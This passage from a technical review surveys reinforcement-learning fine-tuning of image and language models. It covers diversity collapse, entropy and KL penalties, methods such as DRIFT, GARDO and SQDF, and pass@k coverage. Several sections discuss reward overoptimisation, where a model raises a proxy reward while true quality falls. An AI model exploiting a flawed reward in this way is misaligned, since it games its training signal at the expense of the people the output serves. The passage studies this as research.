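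Recall measures coverage as the share of the reference model's images that have a generated image close by. Any move away from the reference model therefore counts as a loss, even a move towards more variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying the sampling method CADS to Stable Diffusion v1.5 increased variety, measured by DreamSim distance, from 0.748 to 0.781, but lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.66.

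### Similar images under constant policy entropy

In flow models, policy entropy misses the loss of diversity completely. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, found that images grew more alike during Flow-GRPO training while policy entropy stayed constant. The reason is the sampler. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian whose variance $s_t^2$ comes from a fixed noise schedule, and the entropy of this Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is

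$$\mathcal{H}_t = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\, s_t^2).$$

The formula contains no model parameters because training changes the mean of each step, and the entropy of a Gaussian doesn't depend on its mean.

A one-dimensional example shows how outputs can still collapse. Suppose the starting point has a variance of 1 and a single step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outputs have a variance of 1.01 if the policy uses the starting point as its mean, but only 0.01 if it always uses 0, even though the policy entropy is the same in both cases. More generally, the entropy of a whole denoising path equals the entropy of the final image plus the uncertainty about the path once the image is known. This total is fixed, so when the images become more alike, more of the different paths must lead to the same images.

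An entropy bonus therefore can't favour one policy over another. Estimated from samples, it only favours trajectories that happened to draw larger noise.

Tan and colleagues move the calculation into the feature space of an image encoder. FLUX.1-dev, their main test model, denoises a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels. Let $\phi$ be the combination of that decoder and an encoder such as PickScore's, and let $m_t$ be the old policy's mean for the next step. Their perceptual entropy is then, up to a constant,

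$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(m_t)\|^2}{2 s_t^2}\right].$$

It is large when the random noise in a step changes what the encoder detects, and small otherwise. Despite the name, it isn't strictly the entropy of the images' features, because the definition omits the correction for how $\phi$ stretches space. It also measures only the effect of one step's noise, not how far apart two finished images are. At early steps, the encoder processes images that are still mostly noise.

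Perc-EC adds this quantity, weighted by λ, to each trajectory's reward. Perc-VC also subtracts the corresponding quantity in the generator's own compressed space. For fresh samples, this second quantity depends only on the size of the noise, so subtracting it mostly removes the extra reward for unusually large noise draws.

The evaluation used 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The table gives the PickScore reward and two diversity measures based on DINO features. The perceptual methods in the table use PickScore's encoder.

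| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | DINO distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 0.61 | 3.61 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

Flow-GRPO reduced the distance by 23% and the Vendi score by 45% on the same images. The ordinary entropy bonus did not reverse either loss, as the formula predicts. Perc-VC at its low setting kept as much variety as the KL penalty did, with a much higher reward. Doubling λ in Perc-EC raised variety above the pretrained level, but PickScore fell from 0.240 to 0.235.

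In one ablation, Tan and colleagues replaced perceptual entropy with ordinary policy entropy in Perc-EC. The DINO distance was still 0.61, compared with 0.66 for the perceptual version, so more than half of the improvement over Flow-GRPO came without the perceptual measure. Random variation in the reward weakens selection, which may partly explain this. Their combined quality-and-diversity score is not comparable across tables, because it rescales every metric to the range of methods in the same table. Untrained FLUX.1-dev, for example, gets 0.195 in one table and 0.285 in another.

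### Rewarding variety with DiverseGRPO and DRIFT

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus to uncommon images. For each prompt, the method computes DreamSim distances between all the images in the group and uses them to cluster the images. An image in a cluster of size $n_k$, out of $N$ images, gets an extra reward proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$. If 16 images form clusters of 12 and 4, the factor is about 1.15 for images in the larger cluster and 2 for those in the smaller one. The bonus doesn't depend on quality, so a failed image that resembles nothing else gets the largest bonus, and only its ordinary reward can offset this. Dividing the reward by a measure of crowding avoids this problem, since an output with zero reward still gets zero.

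DiverseGRPO also changes the penalty for leaving the reference model. To find when images become distinct, the paper compared groups of images that shared their first denoising steps and were then denoised separately. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual per-step KL penalty divides the squared distance between the fine-tuned and reference models' means by the noise variance. This variance is largest at the start, so the penalty is weakest when the composition forms. DiverseGRPO penalises the squared distance without dividing by the variance for the first four steps, then drops the penalty.

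With PickScore as the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the early-step penalty and bonus together gave an average DreamSim distance of 0.152, against 0.128 for Flow-GRPO, at nearly equal PickScores (0.884 and 0.881). The diversity gain was 14% both on FLUX.1-dev and with a different reward, HPSv3. The penalty helped by itself, and the bonus added more. Diversity still fell as training continued, but more slowly than with Flow-GRPO. The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty because the penalty slowed its quality gains too much for a comparison at equal quality. The main comparison also omits the pretrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the original diversity remained.

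DRIFT, the method from *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, has three parts:

- **Reward shaping:** each image gets a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. A cap limits the bonus for outliers. The method computes a separate advantage for the bonus and adds it to the ordinary one with a weight λ.
- **Prompt noise:** during training, random noise perturbs the prompt's embedding, strongly at early denoising steps and less later. Adding the noise only at test time brought no noticeable gain.
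- **Concentrated sampling:** the model generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that forms the tightest cluster.

The last part trains on images that resemble one another, which may seem counterproductive. Liu and colleagues argue that outliers with extreme rewards sharpen the policy too quickly. Selection uses DreamSim distance rather than reward, but they found that rewards varied less within tight clusters than among widely separated images. With 16 candidates per prompt, training on the selected eight gave a distance of 0.582 and a normalised reward of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 when training on all 16.

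Stable Diffusion v1.5 was fine-tuned on prompts for 45 animals, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on more complex scenes. These are the DreamSim distances and normalised rewards after training on PickScore, measured on 40 images for each of 40 prompts.

| | SD v1.5 distance | SD v1.5 reward | SD 3.5 distance | SD 3.5 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.748 | 0.27 | 0.647 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.59 | 0.376 | 0.74 |
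| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.65 | 0.440 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.92 | 0.469 | 0.91 |

GRPO removed 49% of the diversity of the older model, v1.5, and 42% of that of the newer one, 3.5. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 recovered little of this loss. DRIFT recovered about half of it on v1.5 and a third on 3.5, and DiverseGRPO recovered about a fifth on v1.5 and a quarter on 3.5.

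DRIFT's advantage is probably smaller than these distances suggest, because its bonus uses the same DreamSim distance. Measured by CLIP distance, diversity on v1.5 fell 59% with GRPO and 47% with DRIFT. CLIP is one of DreamSim's components, so this check isn't fully independent either. DRIFT covered only 30% of the reference model's range on v1.5 and 17% on 3.5, as measured by recall, though changes of style also lower recall. The Vendi scores in the same comparison reach 79 for the untrained v1.5. A score for one prompt can't exceed 40, the number of images per prompt, so these scores must pool images from different prompts and include the variety between prompts.

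On 200 prompts for the newer model, DRIFT's distance was 0.459, compared with 0.449 for the best competing trained method. On 100 prompts for v1.5, the gap was much wider (0.627 compared with 0.513).

According to its abstract, DRIFT achieves 4 to 81% more diversity than the baselines at matched reward and 14 to 56% more reward at matched diversity. To compare diversity, the protocol picks a DRIFT checkpoint whose reward is just above a baseline's. To compare reward, it picks one whose diversity is just above the baseline's. But the percentages are ratios between table rows in which DRIFT's reward is far above the baselines'. Either a single DRIFT checkpoint was better on both reward and diversity, or DRIFT's row combines results from different checkpoints.

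The ablation raises a similar question. It lists gains of 49.8% in distance and 55.0% in reward for reward shaping alone. These are the same as the DRIFT row's gains over the GRPO row for v1.5, so the DRIFT row appears to show reward shaping without the other two parts. For the full method, the ablation lists gains of 84% in distance and 127% in reward. A 127% gain over GRPO's reward of 0.59 would give a reward above 1.3, but the scale ends at 1, so this figure must use another baseline.

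At moderate settings, both methods increased variety without lowering reward. One plausible explanation is that a wider range of samples lets training find more good images. However, a large λ in DRIFT slowed the rise of the reward. Concentrated sampling also required more computation, which made each training epoch 28% longer.

### Entropy and wrong answers in language models

In language models, policy entropy does change during training, but part of a fall can be harmless. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a model's answers by correctness. If ρ is the probability of a correct answer, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the distributions of correct and wrong answers, then

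$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho\, H(\pi^+) + (1-\rho)\, H(\pi^-),$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome itself, at most 0.69.

Suppose $H(\pi^+)$ is 30 and $H(\pi^-)$ is 90. When accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, total entropy falls from 72.6 to 42.5, although the correct answers are exactly as varied as before. Such a gap between the two entropies is realistic. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, Huang and colleagues found that the entropy among wrong answers was usually several times the entropy among correct ones. A fall in total entropy therefore doesn't show whether useful variety has been lost, so $H(\pi^+)$ is the quantity to track.

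The KL penalty splits in the same way, into parts that penalize changes in accuracy, in the mix of correct answers and in the mix of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues penalize only changes in the mix of correct answers, using the conditional KL penalty $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi^+_{\text{ref}})$. To estimate its gradient, they compute $d_i = \log \pi(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$ for each correct answer in a group and subtract the average over the group's correct answers. They then multiply the difference by β and subtract the result from the answer's reward.

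Suppose three correct answers have $d$ values of 3, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so with β = 0.1 the first answer's reward falls by 0.2, the second's stays the same and the third's rises by 0.2. If training had doubled the probability of all three, each would have $d = \log 2$ and their rewards would not change, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would lower all three.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a model can in principle reach perfect accuracy with zero conditional penalty, so β can be large without opposing the reward. In training, a conditional penalty with β = 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with β = 0.3, and accuracy was consistently higher. The penalty still interfered somewhat with the reward, because updating a neural network on one answer also changes others. The penalty estimate is also weak on hard problems, because a group with only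 one correct answer offers nothing to compare it with and the penalty is zero. The method protects the reference model's mix of correct answers, but it doesn't make rare correct answers more common.

### How training narrows text

Random error in the updates can reduce variety even when the updates favour no answer on average. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 0.693. If noise moves the split to 60:40 or 40:60 with equal chance, each answer's average probability is unchanged, but entropy falls to 0.673 either way. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, provided that entropy is concave along each update. The theorem also covers a reward of −1 for every sample, which pushes common answers down more often than rare ones and so tends to raise entropy. Entropy can then fall on average only if the rare drops are large, and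 the drops were especially pronounced in their experiments with this reward. This kind of drift could help to explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the less likely of two equally rewarded numbers. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise, and it also slowed the fall in entropy in Huang and colleagues' ablation.

Another mechanism comes from how language models share information between contexts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) examines the last stage of the network, where a matrix turns a feature vector for the text so far into scores for the next token. When training makes a token more likely in one context, the change to this matrix also affects that token's score in other contexts, in proportion to the similarity of their feature vectors. These vectors are quite similar, with an average cosine similarity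 across different samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction.

Tomihari proves that when feature vectors never point in opposing directions, this part of the update always gives its largest boost to the token the model sampled, whatever the new context is. Sampled tokens mostly already have high probability, so rewarding them makes the model more confident in every context. The argument applies to positive rewards, but GRPO also gives negative advantages, which lower the probability of sampled tokens, and the proof doesn't establish how the two balance. Predictions did become more concentrated in Tomihari's GRPO runs, but we can't tell from rising confidence how much of the change is lost diversity among good answers.

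In text, too, the size of the measured loss depends on the measure used. In GX-Chen and colleagues' creative question-answering task, GRPO reduced variety in meaning by 12% but barely changed the number of functionally distinct answers. The result comes from one small model on one task, so it is not a general estimate of the loss.

### When less variety is a harm

If a problem has one right answer and the user wants only that answer, training is supposed to remove the variety among wrong answers. It is also supposed to remove garbled text and images that ignore the prompt.

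In creative work, people often ask for several drafts to choose from. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO produced nearly identical expressions and camera angles for the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute". Each picture may be good, but pictures this similar give the user little choice.

Search also needs diversity, because a program that tests many candidate solutions wastes computation when it repeats a failed attempt. Reinforcement learning is itself a search of this kind, and when a model's samples are all alike, GRPO has few real differences to learn from.

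The harm from lost diversity is hardest to notice when a question has several defensible answers. A model that always argues for the same side of a policy dispute can satisfy each user, even though users as a group see one view instead of several. An average diversity measure may also miss the loss, because portraits can vary in pose, lighting and background while all showing people of the same age and ethnicity. An evaluator has to measure age and ethnicity directly to detect this.

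The image results above don't separate good variety from bad, because the distances are averaged over all images, including failures. Before GRPO training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a normalised reward of only 0.17, so some of the 42% drop in diversity may have come from producing fewer poor images. Measuring distances only among images that match the prompt would exclude the failures, much as $H(\pi^+)$ does for text.

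## Overoptimising an imperfect reward

The reward that training raises, called the proxy reward, usually stands in for a quality that is harder to measure, called the true reward. For example, the Aesthetic Score stands in for people's taste, and a text-reading program's score stands in for how well a shop sign is made. Reward overoptimisation begins when further gains in the proxy reward leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

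Overoptimisation and diversity collapse often occur together, but either can happen alone. Suppose a user wants a picture of a red cube on a table, and the reward matches her judgement exactly. A model that draws the same excellent picture every time correctly gets the top score, so diversity has collapsed without any overoptimisation. Now suppose the reward depends only on whether the words on a shop sign are legible. A model could draw many different streets, all blurred and full of artefacts except for the crisp lettering. These pictures vary a lot and score highly, but they are worse than the ones the model drew before training.

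### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in language models. Human judgements of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy on each proxy with PPO, without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy score and the true reward.

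The true reward rose and then fell. With the starting policy's score set to zero, this formula fitted the curves well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the slope $a - b - b\log d$ is zero when $\log d = 1.5$. The true reward peaks there, at $d \approx 4.5$ (a KL divergence of about 20), with a value of 1.79. It falls to 1.35 at $d = 8$, and the whole gain is lost at $d \approx 12.2$ (a KL divergence of about 148).

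Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ but almost the same $a$, and a small change in $b$ shifts the peak considerably. With $b = 0.3$, the peak moves out to $d \approx 10.3$ and its height rises to 3.1.

Researchers define the problem differently. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimisation" only where the true reward falls as the proxy rises, which on the example curve is beyond 4.5. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, call a proxy hackable if maximising it can leave the true reward lower than the reference model's. On the example curve, the true reward is that low only beyond 12.2.

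Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the true reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise with the same variance, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never declines.

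The distance $d$ is useful only for comparing results within one method. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, needs much less KL than reinforcement learning to gain or lose true reward. Under best-of-$n$, true reward follows the curve $d(a - bd)$. The team chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

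Later work supports the rise and fall in true reward more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward, the same formula fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential. Gao and colleagues also found that more preference data gave higher true reward, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that they identified no explicit law for this effect.

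All these curves use a model as the judge, so they can't show the errors that arise when its judgments don't match what people want.

### Signs of overoptimisation in images

A common test for image models is to score their outputs with rewards not used in training. If the Aesthetic Score rises while ImageReward falls, the model has probably found features that raise only the Aesthetic Score. Prompt-alignment scores are especially useful here, because the Aesthetic Score does not take the prompt into account. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) show images from four checkpoints of one training run, in which the requested subjects turn into abstract textures as the aesthetic score rises. They call this semantic collapse and measure diversity separately, with LPIPS and DreamSim.

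A held-out reward is still a proxy. Many of these scorers were trained on similar human choices, so they may make the same errors, and the held-out scorer can also misjudge an unusual image. A higher held-out score is also weak evidence of improvement if that scorer is closely related to the training reward.

Human judgement is the more direct check, but neither Kang and colleagues nor He and colleagues report a human study. They base their claims about quality on automatic scores and sample images.

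### Entropy-regularised control

A cleaner test is possible when the true reward is known but hidden from training. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, using eight-letter DNA sequences, where the true reward is how strongly a sequence binds to a human protein.

Their method, ELEGANT, aims at the target distribution of the KL-penalised objective. To reach it, ELEGANT also trains the distribution of the starting noise, which the usual per-step penalty leaves fixed. Training has three stages:

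1. It generates samples with the pretrained model and fits a network that predicts the final reward from the starting noise.
2. It trains a second diffusion process to produce promising starting noise, with a penalty for straying from the original noise distribution.
3. It trains a correction $u$ to the denoising process, using the gradient of the reward and a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\int \|u\|^2/\sigma_t^2\,dt$, where $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the random noise.

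Without β, the integral is the KL divergence between the corrected and original denoising paths from the same starting point. Large corrections therefore increase this divergence the most where the process adds little noise.

| DNA binding | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient, no KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Reward gradient, late steps only | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.99 | 0.84 |
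| ELEGANT | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The unpenalised model had both problems. It generated the same sequence every time, and its true reward was the lowest in the table despite a perfect learned reward. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the true reward had peaked earlier in training.

ELEGANT lost more than half of the sequence diversity in a comparison that used a weaker penalty. Two of its sequences differed by 2.5 edits on average, compared with 5.3 before training and 2.2 for PPO with a KL penalty. On images, Uehara and colleagues found that ELEGANT drifted less from the pretrained model than unpenalised training did, but they had no true reward to check.

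### Soft Q-based fine-tuning

ELEGANT sends the reward's gradient through the whole denoising process. Soft Q-based Diffusion Finetuning (SQDF), the method of Kang and colleagues, sends it through a single denoising step and a prediction of the finished image. It starts from the soft Q-function, which gives the value of moving from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, counting both the final reward and future KL costs:

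$$Q(x_t,x_{t-1}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)\,\big|\,x_{t-1}\big] \approx r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big).$$

The exact value averages over all the images that the reference model could still reach from $x_{t-1}$. The approximation scores only the predicted clean image, $\hat x_0$, so there is no need to train a value network. The loss for one step is then

$$-\gamma^{\,t-1}\, r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\big).$$

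Ordinary predictions of $\hat x_0$ are poor when the image is still mostly noise. SQDF therefore uses a consistency model, a network trained to map a noisy image directly to a clean one. It also keeps past samples in a replay buffer and trains on them again.

The discount γ reduces the weight of the reward at early denoising steps, while the KL penalty keeps its full weight. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the reward counts for only 0.6% as much at the first step as at the last. Kang and colleagues discount the early steps because they have little influence on the final image and because predictions of the clean image are least accurate there, which makes the reward signal unreliable. The first reason fits poorly with the DiverseGRPO experiments, in which the early steps accounted for most of the change in diversity, but the second doesn't conflict with them. Training without the discount eventually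 reached a higher Aesthetic Score but lost more alignment and diversity.

These results come from training SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on the Aesthetic Score. DRaFT is an earlier method that sends the reward's gradient back through the denoising process.

| | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DRaFT | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
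| SQDF | 7.86 | 1.21 | 0.57 |

DRaFT lost a third of its diversity, although its ImageReward score hardly changed. This is close to the red cube case, with a clear loss of variety but little sign of overoptimisation on that scorer. SQDF did better on all three measures but still lost 21% of its diversity, and 23% on the older Stable Diffusion v1.5.

Kang and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty for SQDF, DRaFT and DDPO. SQDF mostly gave the best combinations of reward, alignment and diversity, though each curve has only three penalty settings. The benefit of the replay buffer is less certain. Removing it raised the Aesthetic Score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered the DreamSim distance from 0.58 to 0.56, which could be another point on the same trade-off between reward and diversity.

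Lee and colleagues argue that methods like SQDF still have a large error because they predict the clean image at noisy steps. They redesigned four existing methods, using reward gradients from finished images where gradients were available. One redesign, which needs no reward gradient, reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for an earlier method. They call their trade-offs between reward and drift competitive, so they mainly claim faster training rather than a clearly better trade-off.

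### Penalising only the doubtful images

GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward seems unreliable. It ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of its batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two, a mean of 25%, gets an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. GARDO starts by penalising only the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty and adjusts this share during training.

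GARDO also updates the reference model, replacing it with the current policy when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. There is therefore no fixed limit on how far a long run can move from the pretrained model.

To encourage variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, so a bad image gets no credit for being unusual. Because these distances are usually well below 1, the formula as written shrinks most of the positive advantages, especially those of near-duplicates, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying diverse images.

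The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. PickScore and HPSv3 played no part in training.

| | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
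| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of unpenalised training with much less damage, and its diversity term improved both held-out scores, PickScore and HPSv3. But the uniform penalty scored higher than GARDO on both, and GARDO ended slightly below the pretrained model. The paper also counts the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as unseen rewards. GARDO doesn't train to raise them, but it uses them to choose which images to penalise, so they are not independent tests.

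The uniform-penalty run also omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without a KL penalty, that change alone raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

He and colleagues repeated the GenEval test with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning algorithm that does not need the probabilities of denoising steps. After 400 steps, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 with a uniform penalty. Diversity still fell from 21.8 to 14.6 with GARDO, even though HPSv3 rose well above its starting value.

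### Is staying close enough?

The usual argument for a KL penalty is that a learned reward is accurate on outputs like those it was trained on, so a policy that stays near them is safe. This argument relies on average accuracy, and a reward can be accurate on average but seriously wrong on a few outputs.

Suppose 99% of the reference model's images are ordinary, with proxy and true rewards both equal to 0.5. The other 1% are defective, with a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1. The proxy's mean squared error is only 0.01. At β = 0.1, however, the target distribution multiplies the odds of a defective image by $e^5 \approx 148$, so 60% of its outputs are defective. The average proxy reward rises from 0.505 to 0.80, while the average true reward falls from 0.495 to 0.20. The KL divergence is only about 2.1, and the reference model could already produce all of these outputs.

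The experiments also suggest that keeping the model close to its starting point is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. The KL penalty Gao and colleagues added did not improve the true reward at any given KL distance. It acted like stopping the training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the hyperparameters.

In the DNA experiments, guidance's drift from the pretrained model was a poor indicator of how far it had exploited the proxy reward. Guidance, which steers a pretrained model with the reward's gradient as it generates, had a KL divergence of 709, compared with 82 for ELEGANT. Yet in the test of true reward, guidance had a smaller gap between learned and true reward, 0.05 against ELEGANT's 0.11. It was still not the better method, because its true reward of 0.76 was lower than ELEGANT's.

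In a comparison by Kang and colleagues, a KL penalty wasn't enough by itself to keep images faithful to their prompts. All the methods used one, and each was allowed 15,360 queries to the Aesthetic Score. PPO reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.63 with an ImageReward of −1.35. One version of SEIKO, which trains on the gradient of a learned copy of the score, reached 7.80 with an ImageReward of −1.69. The corresponding version of SQDF reached 7.87 and 1.14. The penalty coefficients differed and the comparison gives no KL distances, so stronger penalties might have helped PPO and SEIKO.

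A uniform penalty restrains overoptimisation, as the GenEval results show, but it also slows training because it penalises real improvements as heavily as false ones. In the GARDO comparison, a run with the uniform penalty reached only 0.81 on GenEval after 2,000 steps, whereas in the Flow-GRPO experiments a penalised run eventually reached 0.95 with almost no loss on a general measure of image quality. On GenEval, the penalty may therefore slow training more than it reduces final accuracy.

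The penalty also suppresses good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Under the target distribution, an output that the reference model produces a tenth as often as another needs a reward $2.3\beta$ higher to become equally likely. He and colleagues tested this by training a model to draw one to nine objects and then asking for ten, which the pretrained model drew correctly 1% of the time. Accuracy on ten objects reached 9% with a uniform penalty of β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. The weaker penalty therefore barely reduced accuracy on ten objects, but on the counts used in training it reached only 56%, compared with 77% without a penalty.

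## Generalisation to new inputs and retention of earlier abilities

After training on mathematics, a model might solve more new problems at the first attempt, solve fewer of the hardest ones even with a thousand attempts, and get worse at following instructions. These are three different results: accuracy on unseen problems, coverage of hard problems over many attempts, and retention of abilities that the reward does not test. (Transfer to another reward or another number of denoising steps is a separate question.)

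In an early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalised better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but made outputs less varied. Both findings have broadly held for newer models trained on checkable answers. However, the gain on new problems can level off early, and the loss of variety depends on the KL penalty and the length of training.

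### Counting solved problems with pass@k

Researchers usually measure coverage with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

Suppose a base model solves each problem on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99%. Suppose a tuned model solves half of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 45%, but its pass@100 is 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k from 14 attempts onwards.

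To estimate pass@k, an evaluator draws $n \ge k$ answers to a problem, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, half of the possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

A model may still be able to solve a problem that counts as unsolved, since a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the $k$ answers is right.

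### Accuracy and coverage during training

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

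In one experiment, they followed a single training run of Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO without a KL penalty on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a separate benchmark. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
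|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

In the first 150 steps, nearly all of the improvement carried over to new problems. Over the next 300, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, while test pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. The later training therefore brought little benefit on new problems and reduced coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) approaches the loss of diversity as a matter of training for too long, which fits these numbers. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on answers that a program can check.)

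The coverage result has exceptions. Yue and colleagues tested five other algorithms besides GRPO, including PPO. Models trained with each of the six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, as did models trained with three of the six on the Omni-MATH test problems. The GRPO figures in this comparison come from step 150, when the table shows little loss of coverage.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly. But one of the two base-model solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two errors that cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 for a sum that should be 905. Guessing is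 still unlikely to explain the whole result, because base models also overtook tuned ones in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

The tuned model's lower randomness explains part of the gap in coverage. Raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its coverage a little, but not to the base model's level.

### Whether the base model is a ceiling

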